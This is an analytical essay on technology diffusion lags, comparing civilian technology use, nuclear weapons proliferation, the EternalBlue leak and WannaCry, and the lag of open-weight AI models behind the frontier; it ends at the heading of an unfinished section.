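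The statistical evidence for a reversal is also thin. The three generations of network supply 98 usable estimates, but only 15 come from advanced economies, so the benchmark for each generation rests on about five countries. From these data, Fink and colleagues estimate that relative intensity in developing economies now rises by 1.22% for each year later that a technology was invented. That estimate rests on only three technologies, whose averages go from 110% to 98% to 135%. Another of their regressions gives 0.45% a year, but it does not give the newer technologies their own starting level, so the jump from low figures for telephones and the internet to high figures for network coverage shows up as a trend.

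Two chapters of WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* give conflicting accounts of the gap in how intensively countries use technologies. The opening chapter says the gap is narrowing for recent technologies, but cautions that this may reflect how cheap and easy to scale those technologies are. The chapter on digital technology says the gap there has widened.

Developing countries got mobile networks quickly and extended them to most of their people, and some then built heavily used services on them. The usual example is Kenya's M-Pesa, which moves money between basic phones without an internet connection. The reversal is real for availability, but the evidence on use suggests the opposite. It is easy to mistake availability for use with generative AI too, since people can open a chatbot in almost every country.

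### Why use stays low

In Comin and Mestieri's model, intensity falls for either of two reasons. A tax, or anything that acts like one, raises the price of equipment, or fewer firms find a use for the technology. A tax at rate ζ multiplies intensity by (1 + ζ)^−0.3. Doubling the price of equipment (ζ = 1) therefore cuts intensity by 19% and, through the price response described earlier, cuts output from the technology by about 60%. For price alone to bring intensity down to 53%, the equipment would have to cost about eight times as much. That seems too much for most technologies, though the "tax" in the model covers more than tariffs, including political opposition from established interests and a lack of credit to buy the technology.

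Countries may also use a technology less because they lack its complements. A car is of little use without roads, filling stations and mechanics. Even in a village with electricity, a household that owns one lamp will use very little power until it can afford a refrigerator. Fink and colleagues add that firms may have to reorganise or learn new ways of managing before they profit from a technology, as factory owners did with electric motors.

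A country can also have infrastructure that is unreliable. According to WIPO, undersea cables carry more than 99% of international data traffic, and the failure of four cables in March 2024 caused major internet outages in ten African countries.

Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?* reports the trade body's survey finding that two thirds of people who have mobile internet coverage but stay offline do not own a mobile phone. Among people who know about mobile internet but have not started using it, the main obstacles are the price of a handset and a lack of literacy or digital skills. ITU (2025) reports the same obstacles in Sub-Saharan Africa, along with a shortage of local content.

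All this helps to explain why use is low, but not why the gap widened over two centuries. For the gap to widen, either conditions in poorer countries must have worsened relative to rich ones, or newer technologies must be harder to use there than older ones were. Comin and Mestieri looked briefly at the second possibility and found little evidence for it. Newer technologies do not need noticeably more capital than older ones. Railways were expensive, for example, while the internet is comparatively cheap for its users. As for the first possibility, geography has stayed the same and the quality of institutions has converged. Comin and Mestieri leave open why the gap widened.

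### One figure for a whole country

An intensity estimate describes a country's total use, and very different distributions can produce the same total. For example, two countries of 50 million people could have the same total computer use. In the first, everyone uses computers at 1% of the average rate in a rich country. In the second, 1% of people use them at the full rich-country rate and nobody else uses them. The second country would have 500,000 people who are as practised as their counterparts abroad.

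The estimates cannot distinguish between these countries, and the difference is most of what matters for dangerous capabilities. The common causes of low intensity restrain a population much more than they restrain a small, well-funded group inside it. Such a group can buy its own computers and pay for a reliable connection. It needs to recruit only a few skilled people, so low literacy in the wider population is less of an obstacle. Low intensity may still reduce the number of groups able to do this, since a country where few people use computers probably trains fewer programmers, but it doesn't limit how capable the best groups can be.

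## The spread of nuclear weapons under controls

The United States built the first nuclear weapons and, unlike the makers of cars or telephones, tried to stop anyone else from having them. Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation* describes how officials on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, tried to secure the rights to all significant known deposits of uranium ore. After the war the United States kept its methods strictly secret, but the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes that this stopped neither the Soviet Union nor Britain from building their own weapons.

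The bomb also has a clear starting date, the first test in July 1945, when the weapon already worked.

| State | Programme began | First weapon | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | Test, 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1941 | Test, 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1954 | Test, 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1956 | Test, 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | 1955 | Untested, 1966 or 1967 | 21 or 22 |
| India | 1964 | Test, 1974 | 29 |
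| South Africa | 1971 | Untested, 1979 | 34 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Test, 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | 1982 | Test, 2006 | 61 |

The programme dates, and the weapon dates for Israel and South Africa, come from Jo and Gartzke's (2006) *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*. They date the start of a programme to the year a leader authorised it or, where that is secret, to the year the country's nuclear activity visibly increased. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states including the United States.

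A first test is a convenient but sometimes misleading marker of adoption. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Jo and Gartzke date its possession of weapons to 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. They date Pakistan's to 1987, eleven years before it tested. Measured by possession, Pakistan's lag is 42 years and India's 43, which reverses their order in the table.

Seven of the nine states began their programmes after 1945. Using the possession date for Pakistan, they waited about 20 years on average before starting and then took about 12 years to get a weapon. A forecast based only on how long a bomb takes to build would therefore have missed most of the lag. Not all of the waiting was restraint, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not yet independent states in 1945.

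### Countries that never adopted

The nine lags average 27 years. Fink and colleagues' average for cars is 39 years, so on this comparison the atomic bomb spread faster than the car.

The comparison is misleading because the 27-year average leaves out every country that never built a bomb. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the record ends before the event has happened. As of 2026, a country without nuclear weapons has a lag of at least 81 years, and nobody knows the final figure. Without these countries, the average measures only how long the adopters took, not how far the weapon spread.

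How much this matters depends on which countries count as potential adopters. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count the countries that built plants able to make the explosive material for a bomb, some of them only on a laboratory scale. They also arrive at 31, though by a different criterion. Leaving out the United States, which had no one to follow, gives these results:

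| Followers counted | Number | Acquired weapons | Years until half had acquired them |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that acquired weapons | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| States that launched a programme | 16 | 9 | 53 |
| States able to make the material | 30 | 9 | Not reached after 81 |

A simple correction for censoring divides all the years that countries have waited, including those still waiting, by the number of adoptions. For the 30 states able to make the material, the nine adopters waited 243 years in total and the other 21 have waited 81 years each:

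(243 + 21 × 81) / 9 = 216 years

That is eight times the average for adopters alone, which shows how heavily the answer depends on the countries that the simple average leaves out. It is not a forecast, because the formula assumes that each country had the same chance of adopting every year since 1945, and many of them could not have made the material until decades later. Some have also given up for good and are not really waiting to adopt.

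The civilian estimates also leave out non-adopters. This distorts the results little for the telephone, because almost every country eventually adopted it. But when others are trying to withhold a technology, the countries without it provide most of the evidence about its spread.

However, censoring does not affect the lag of the first follower, and the American monopoly lasted four years. A control regime can therefore keep the number of holders small even if it fails to preserve a monopoly for long.

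### The forecasts of the early 1960s

American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a nuclear weapon later than it did, and other countries to follow sooner than they did. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts the forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. A 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

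By the early 1960s, officials expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In early 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

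Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China and Israel had weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built a weapon in 1979. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. At the end of the 1970s, eight countries worldwide had built or tested a nuclear device. Pakistan and North Korea, the two most recent adopters, were not on McNamara's list.

Healey's premise explains much of the error. The ability to build a bomb did spread roughly as the forecasters expected, but they assumed that countries able to build one would do so. The warnings may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted, since treaty negotiations began in earnest in 1965. The failed forecasts therefore cannot show how many nuclear states there would have been if nobody had acted on them.

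### Making the material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium with a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than ore contains. Producing one of these fissile materials is the hardest step in building a bomb. To enrich uranium in a centrifuge, engineers turn it into a gas and spin it at high speed, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so engineers link many together in a cascade.

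The first enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which was expensive and needed hundreds or thousands of megawatts of power. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), the contractor Union Carbide told the US government in 1960 that a small centrifuge plant would need only about four megawatts and would fit in a modest building that was hard to detect. The company estimated that an advanced industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden could be producing weapons material in about 5 years, and an intermediate one such as Israel or Brazil in 6.5 years. A country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about 8 years and outside help. In 1964 Union Carbide lengthened these estimates to between 8 and 9 years for countries without knowledge of American work. Of the six countries it named, only Israel went on to build a bomb.

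Union Carbide then built a cascade itself. Its team of at most 15 people learned to make all the parts and had the cascade running at 80% efficiency within 15 months. The team worked from a Soviet design, an advantage that most countries would lack. The Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had helped develop the design as a prisoner and later reproduced it at the University of Virginia.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues that the technical barrier has since disappeared. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and questioned technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and that the barrier disappeared in the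 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the paper, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with people and equipment that many or most developing countries could now muster.

By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign suppliers. Pakistan's programme, for example, used blueprints that the engineer A. Q. Khan stole from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s.

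Both accounts can be partly right, because the countries best able to build centrifuges were often not the ones that most wanted a bomb. Italy and Sweden each developed the technology alone but did not build weapons. A government may also buy parts abroad to save time, so its purchases do not prove that it had no alternative. Kemp would keep export controls, which he thinks still hold back more advanced centrifuges and make things harder for badly organised states. His evidence weakens the claim that such controls can stop a competent and determined government, but they could still delay one.

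### The 1968 treaty and the alliances behind it

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other signatories promised not to acquire weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear power.

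The treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and inspectors saw only the sites and materials that governments declared. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The 1991 Gulf War exposed a large secret programme in Iraq, and the agency then drew up stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more access. About 140 states have accepted them.

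*Spreading Temptation*, a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, finds that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

Alliances reduced the demand for weapons. The United States offered its allies protection if they gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions within its own bloc. South Korea's president ordered work on a bomb in 1971, and the next year the country agreed with France on a plant to extract plutonium. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 after receiving American guarantees. Taiwan dismantled its extraction facilities in 1976 under outside pressure. Both countries had programmes under way that ended soon after a specific intervention, which is better evidence for political controls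 than the low worldwide total of nuclear states. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes by a joint declaration in 1990, when neither belonged to the treaty.

Robichaud gives most credit to the norm that formed around the treaty, which now has 191 signatories. By joining, and by creating regional zones free of nuclear weapons, governments could assure their neighbours that they were not building a bomb, so the neighbours had less reason to build one. This is plausible, but the norm's effect is hard to isolate because most of these governments had little use for a bomb anyway.

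Leaders' stated reasons do not settle why states seek nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016), which stresses security needs, opens with a remark by Brazil's navy minister of 1979 to 1984, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Brazil had a weapons programme throughout his time in office. The book pairs his remark with one from 1974 by Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who suggested that his country would not divert vast resources to a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. Bhutto had started such a programme two years earlier.

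### Slower projects after 1970

Later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, though they should have gone faster if technical difficulty had been the main obstacle. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) counts seven dedicated weapons projects launched before 1970. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, three succeeded, and those took about 17 years.

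The contrast in success rates depends partly on how Hymans defines a project. He counts only those with a clear commitment from a country's top leaders to produce a bomb. Jo and Gartzke's list also includes wartime Germany and Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan, whose programmes all started before 1970 and ended without a bomb. On their list, 7 of the 12 programmes started before 1970 succeeded, compared with 3 of the 10 later ones if Yugoslavia's 1982 restart counts separately. The success rate still fell, but by less than in Hymans's count. The slowdown among successful projects holds up better. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, the early ones took about 8 years on average and the later ones about 16.

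Hymans doubts that the treaty caused the slowdown, because the slowdown began at least 20 years before export controls and inspections became formidable in the 1990s. He blames poor management instead. Early projects mostly let scientists run their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, while many later ones were under rulers who governed by threats and constant interference. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist said one year, though he privately thought it would take two, and was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. Libya bought everything Khan offered, but much of it was still in its packing crates when inspectors arrived.

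Money does not explain the pattern. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that built a bomb were on average poorer at the start of their projects than the states that failed. China succeeded in the 1960s despite famine, under a general who protected his experts from political interference.

Iran has so far fitted Hymans's expectation of slow progress. Israeli and American assessments in the 1990s mostly predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000, and later ones moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. But mismanagement can't explain all of the delay. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, by Lincy and Milhollin, reports that Iran had thousands of working centrifuges and thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium on the eve of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. By then Iran had mastered the hardest step, so the remaining delay probably owed more to choice and outside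 pressure.

The management and political explanations also apply to different countries. Poor management may explain why Iraq's and Libya's attempts to build a bomb failed. It does little to explain why Japan and Germany, which had excellent engineers, did not build one. Kemp's own explanation for countries like these is political. He thinks most of them valued good relations with the United States and the wider world more than a weapon they did not urgently need.

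### Money and organisational change

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz summarises his adoption-capacity theory, a more general account of why some military innovations spread slowly. In this theory, an innovation spreads more slowly the more money it requires and the more an armed force must reorganise to use it. The money required depends partly on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has a commercial base or only a military one. The difficulty of reorganising depends partly on whether the innovation changes what the force sees as its main task or threatens an elite within it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

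Horowitz's cases fall at different points on these two scales. Aircraft carriers rank high on both. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 but first saw it as a base for aircraft that spotted targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. According to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries gave up on carriers and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them. Suicide bombing shows the organisational side more clearly. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to the difficulty of changing established organisations.

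In this scheme, nuclear weapons need a lot of money but little reorganisation. The expense kept many states from building them, and others chose an alliance with the United States instead. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. He also notes that a state can spend the money over many years and still end up with a significant weapon.

Horowitz's low rating for organisational difficulty is compatible with Hymans's argument, because Horowitz considers how much an army must change to use a finished bomb, while Hymans considers whether a state can run the laboratory that makes one. Someone who can obtain a finished copy avoids only the second obstacle. Falling costs are harder to reconcile with the record after 1970, when bombs should have become easier to afford but successful projects took longer. Cost and organisational change explain why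 most countries could not build a bomb in 1950, but they explain less well why so many that could build one by 1980 had not.

### Physical and political brakes

The need for uranium, enrichment plants, electricity and precision engineering slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but this effect weakened as centrifuges replaced diffusion plants and more countries industrialized. Security guarantees, sanctions and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons depend on political choices, which governments can reverse. For example, an ally that stops believing in American protection may already have the skills to build a bomb.

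Export controls and inspections are political agreements, but they need something physical to control or inspect. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory that is hard for outsiders to detect, but producing fissile material usually requires large facilities or releases detectable traces. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. Even a government that has stolen a complete bomb design still has to make or obtain several kilograms of fissile material. Someone who copies a program faces no obvious equivalent constraint.

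## The leak of the EternalBlue hacking tool

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue to break into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files over a network. Because the tool was a program, anyone who obtained it could copy it at almost no cost, which is not true of a bomb.

### From private use to two global attacks

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. It must therefore have had the tool by about early 2012. *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, says only that the government discovered the flaw some time before 2014. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it, but the agency kept it secret and went on using it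 for years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the Equation Group, outside researchers' name for a spying operation linked to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. How they got the tools was still unknown a year later. The NSA reportedly then warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, though Microsoft would not confirm who had told it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published a large final batch of tools that included EternalBlue. In response, Microsoft told customers in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that existing patches covered most of the tools.

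WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on Friday 12 May. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it locked people's files and demanded a ransom. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that it infected over 300,000 computers in 150 countries within hours, and gives a conservative damage estimate of about $4 billion. *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017), from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, gives a count of more than 200,000 computers. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who activated the worm's kill switch that same evening, writes of millions of systems in the blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026). The kill switch stopped WannaCry from locking machines but not from infecting them, so part of the difference may come from whether a count includes later infections.

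NotPetya followed on 27 June. It spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm and also used EternalBlue. In February 2018 the British and American governments attributed it to the Russian military, which Russia denied. A list from the magazine Wired, carried by Zinio, gives a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage and the approximate losses of six large victims:

| Company | Reported loss |
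|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (construction) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (snacks) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129 million |

These six multinationals' losses add up to about $2.3 billion, so the company figures given here cover less than a quarter of the $10 billion total. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That would leave only $2 billion for all other countries, which is less than the six multinationals lost, so ESET was probably counting infected machines rather than money. The leak also can't account for all of the $10 billion, because NotPetya reached its first victims through the software firm.

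### Why one lag was years and the other four weeks

The first mass attack with EternalBlue came more than five years after the NSA first used the tool, but only 28 days after it was published on 14 April. Before publication, anyone else who wanted the same ability had to find the flaw and write reliable code to exploit it; afterwards they could download the NSA's code.

The attackers changed little of what they downloaded. *Working mechanism of Eternalblue and its application in ransomworm* (2021) compares the leaked code with the versions in both worms. WannaCry's makers had modified it slightly, and NotPetya's copy, once decrypted, was almost identical. Microsoft's analysis describes WannaCry as fairly ordinary ransomware that became a worm when its makers added publicly available exploit code. According to Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue*, several other kinds of malware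 were using the tool within a few weeks of the leak.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem, because every attacker who downloaded EternalBlue could use it repeatedly and pass it on, whereas a thief can fire a stolen missile only once.

One well-resourced agency kept the tool to itself for five years. How long it could do so depended on its security and on whether anyone else found the same flaw. Others caused serious harm four weeks after they could copy the tool. An adoption lag counted from invention, as economists estimate it, would combine the two periods and wrongly suggest that defenders had years to prepare after the leak.

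### Spreading a tool by using it

The NSA had lost exclusive use of some related tools before the leak. According to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, a spying group that researchers link to China used a variant of one of these tools against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later the group, which Symantec also calls Buckeye, attacked an educational institution in Belgium. These attacks came more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and over four months before they published anything.

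Buckeye had a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives attackers hidden access to a computer they have broken into, but it did not have EternalBlue. It installed DoublePulsar with its own tool, which exploited two Windows flaws. Two of the NSA's leaked tools exploited one of these flaws, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. Microsoft did not know about the other until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

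Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured, possibly during an NSA attack on a computer Buckeye could observe. Every use of a secret hacking tool carries this risk, because the attacker has to send code to the target, and a skilled defender who records the traffic can work out how the attack succeeds and build something similar.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and seemed newer, which suggests that it came from another source. The group also never used the NSA's software for managing its tools, so it probably had only a few of them. But in its report, Symantec could not rule out a poorly secured server or an insider, and it described the route as unknown. The report is a better guide than the company's more confident press statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used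 Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, which called this the first case Symantec had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and using them on others.

The tools may then have spread again. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using its tools until at least September 2018. Symantec suggests that the group may have given them to an associate or operated for longer than people thought.

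With these earlier events included, the time until WannaCry depends heavily on where the count begins:

| Starting point | Time until WannaCry |
|---|---|
| The NSA has EternalBlue (by about early 2012) | More than 5 years |
| Buckeye uses related tools (31 March 2016) | About 13 months |
| The Shadow Brokers publish their first samples (August 2016) | About 9 months |
| Microsoft releases the patch (14 March 2017) | 59 days |
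| The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue (14 April 2017) | 28 days |

For software that anyone can copy, a forecast of misuse should start from when its developer loses control of it, regardless of when it was invented. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue in stages. If the Shadow Brokers already had the tool in August 2016, they held it for about eight months without any known mass attack. Buckeye used its tools for espionage, so it had a reason to keep them secret. Mass use began only after EternalBlue was published. A stolen AI model could spread in a similar way, since a government that stole the weights might keep them to itself, while anyone could download a copy posted online.

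### Slow patching

In Toner's terms, the adaptation buffer was the 59 days between the patch for EternalBlue and the WannaCry attack. Organisations could install an update in that time, but many needed longer.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS Digital, the IT body of England's National Health Service (NHS), sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospital trusts to apply the patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack. None of the 88 had passed, and NHS Digital could not order them to fix the problems it found.

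WannaCry locked devices at 34 NHS trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted, some because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. The NHS had not calculated the total cost of the disruption when the National Audit Office reported. By the evening of 14 May, two days into the emergency and two months after the patch came out, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

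Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March, so old computers were only part of the problem. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and did not patch until 13 May, the day after the attack. Some of this equipment was scanners that only the manufacturer could update. The pattern was similar elsewhere. BitSight's *A Growing Risk Ignored* found that 67% of the machines at affected internet addresses ran Windows 7. It also found that nearly 20% of Windows computers at the companies BitSight studied ran XP or Vista in March 2017. BitSight says that neither had a patch, but Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) lists Vista among the systems that the March update covered.

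Estimates of how many computers remained unpatched vary by source. Days after WannaCry, Avast's *WannaCry update* reported that about 15% of users who scanned their systems with the company's tool lacked the patch. Two months later, after both attacks, Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* reported that a free scanner had found over 50,000 vulnerable computers, one in nine of those scanned. People chose to run that scanner, so they were probably more security-conscious than average. A year after WannaCry, Avast told Tech Monitor that 29% of Windows PCs worldwide were still vulnerable, with 40% in Russia and Argentina and 10% in the United States. Avast's two figures may cover different groups of users, so the rise from 15% to 29% doesn't necessarily mean that computers became less safe.

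The number of devices exposing the old file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacked to the internet fell slowly. It was about 2.3 million in 2018, a researcher at Juniper Networks told SecurityWeek, and about one million by May 2020, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020), ESET's news site. Many of these devices may have had the patch, so the totals are upper limits on how many were vulnerable. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) counted only machines that appeared vulnerable and found 5,565 in July 2022. Some of those were probably decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

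Attackers took advantage of the delay. ESET's count of attempted attacks with EternalBlue peaked in the second quarter of 2019, two years after the leak. In early 2020 there were still hundreds of thousands of attempts a day. Many must have failed, but attackers who can automate their attempts lose almost nothing when one fails.

The National Audit Office notes that even NHS organisations that had not installed the update could have prevented infection by managing their firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet. Hutchins argues more broadly that conventional measures can stop even the fastest worms, which have spread automatically since at least 1988. He disputes security vendors' claim that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can stop them. Many NHS trusts did not use the conventional measures available to them in 2017, which is a reason to expect that organisations will also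 be slow to patch the flaws that AI models such as Claude Mythos found in 2026.

### How much one leak can show

People often cite EternalBlue because it did so much damage, which makes it a poor guide to the typical leak. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits* counts twelve Windows tools in the April 2017 release. Nine used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, some as early as 2008, and the other three did not work on supported versions. A forecaster who treats four weeks as the standard lag between leak and attack is generalizing from the most destructive tool in the batch.

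Serious flaws do not always lead to a global attack either. In 2019 Microsoft again issued patches for Windows XP because it was worried that a worm could exploit BlueKeep, a Windows flaw. According to Patch Day Alert, that worm never fully arrived.

The five years of secrecy, however, may be shorter than is typical. Outsiders know how long the NSA kept EternalBlue secret because it leaked. If intelligence agencies have other tools that have stayed secret longer, those tools are missing from the record, just as countries without nuclear weapons are missing from an average of the nuclear states.

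EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, whereas the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which would slow some attackers down. But an AI model could remain dangerous for longer. One update was enough to protect a computer against EternalBlue, while a model that can find new flaws would still be useful to an attacker after defenders had patched the first ones it found.

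## From closed to downloadable AI models, 2019 to 2026

While EternalBlue was a secret tool that someone published against its owner's wishes, most language models have reached the public because a competitor built something similar or a company gave its own model away. Both happened to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

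By November, an equivalent model had been online for more than two months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released a model of the same size that performed about as well. OpenAI had described its method in a paper but had not released the training data, so Gokaslan and Cohen collected a similar set of web pages themselves. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Their release ended the oversight window for GPT-2 after about six months, at a time OpenAI did not choose.

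Anderljung and colleagues collected cases of this kind in 2023. Besides GPT-3 (about seven months) and LLaMA (about a week), their table includes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. They put its delay at about two years, measured to the release of an independent replication called OpenFold. But DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in 2021, so the public could use the model more than a year before OpenFold appeared. For StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia published, the table gives no delay. The cases are too few and too mixed to average.

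Later models are easier to compare because researchers have tested most of them on the same tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, kept its lead for a long time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that no Chinese model overtook it until May 2024, 14 months later. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, came out in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

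### Counting back from the best open model

Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate the open–closed lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model released by then and finds the most recent date when the best model in the world was no better. The lag is the time between that date and the given day. It is similar to a usage lag, such as the 14 years between American and Vietnamese computer use, but it compares capability instead of use and is measured in months.

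Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates how Epoch measures the lag between open models and the frontier. It scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the frontier passed Kimi's score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Epoch averages it over all the days in a period.

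The scores have wide margins of error, with a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. By that rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises to six months. The first rule is generous to open models, and the six-month figure is also defensible.

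The gap in those months averaged 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The increase is too small to show that open models are falling behind.

Epoch's comparison of countries gives longer lags than the comparison of open and closed models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Part of the difference comes from the rule for catching up, which in the comparison of countries required a Chinese model to come within one index point of the American score. American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, also shorten the open–closed lag but not the Chinese one.

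Raschka's figures, from 3 December 2026, are the most recent and use a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed between then and 3 December.

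Release-day lags like the 64 days understate how long most capabilities stayed closed, because they apply only to the highest level the new open model reaches. A new open model usually passes several levels at once, and closed models reached the lower ones earlier. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, but Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 on about 9 June. Unless another open model reached 323 in between, anything that requires that score stayed closed for 148 days.

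### GLM-5.2 and its three lags

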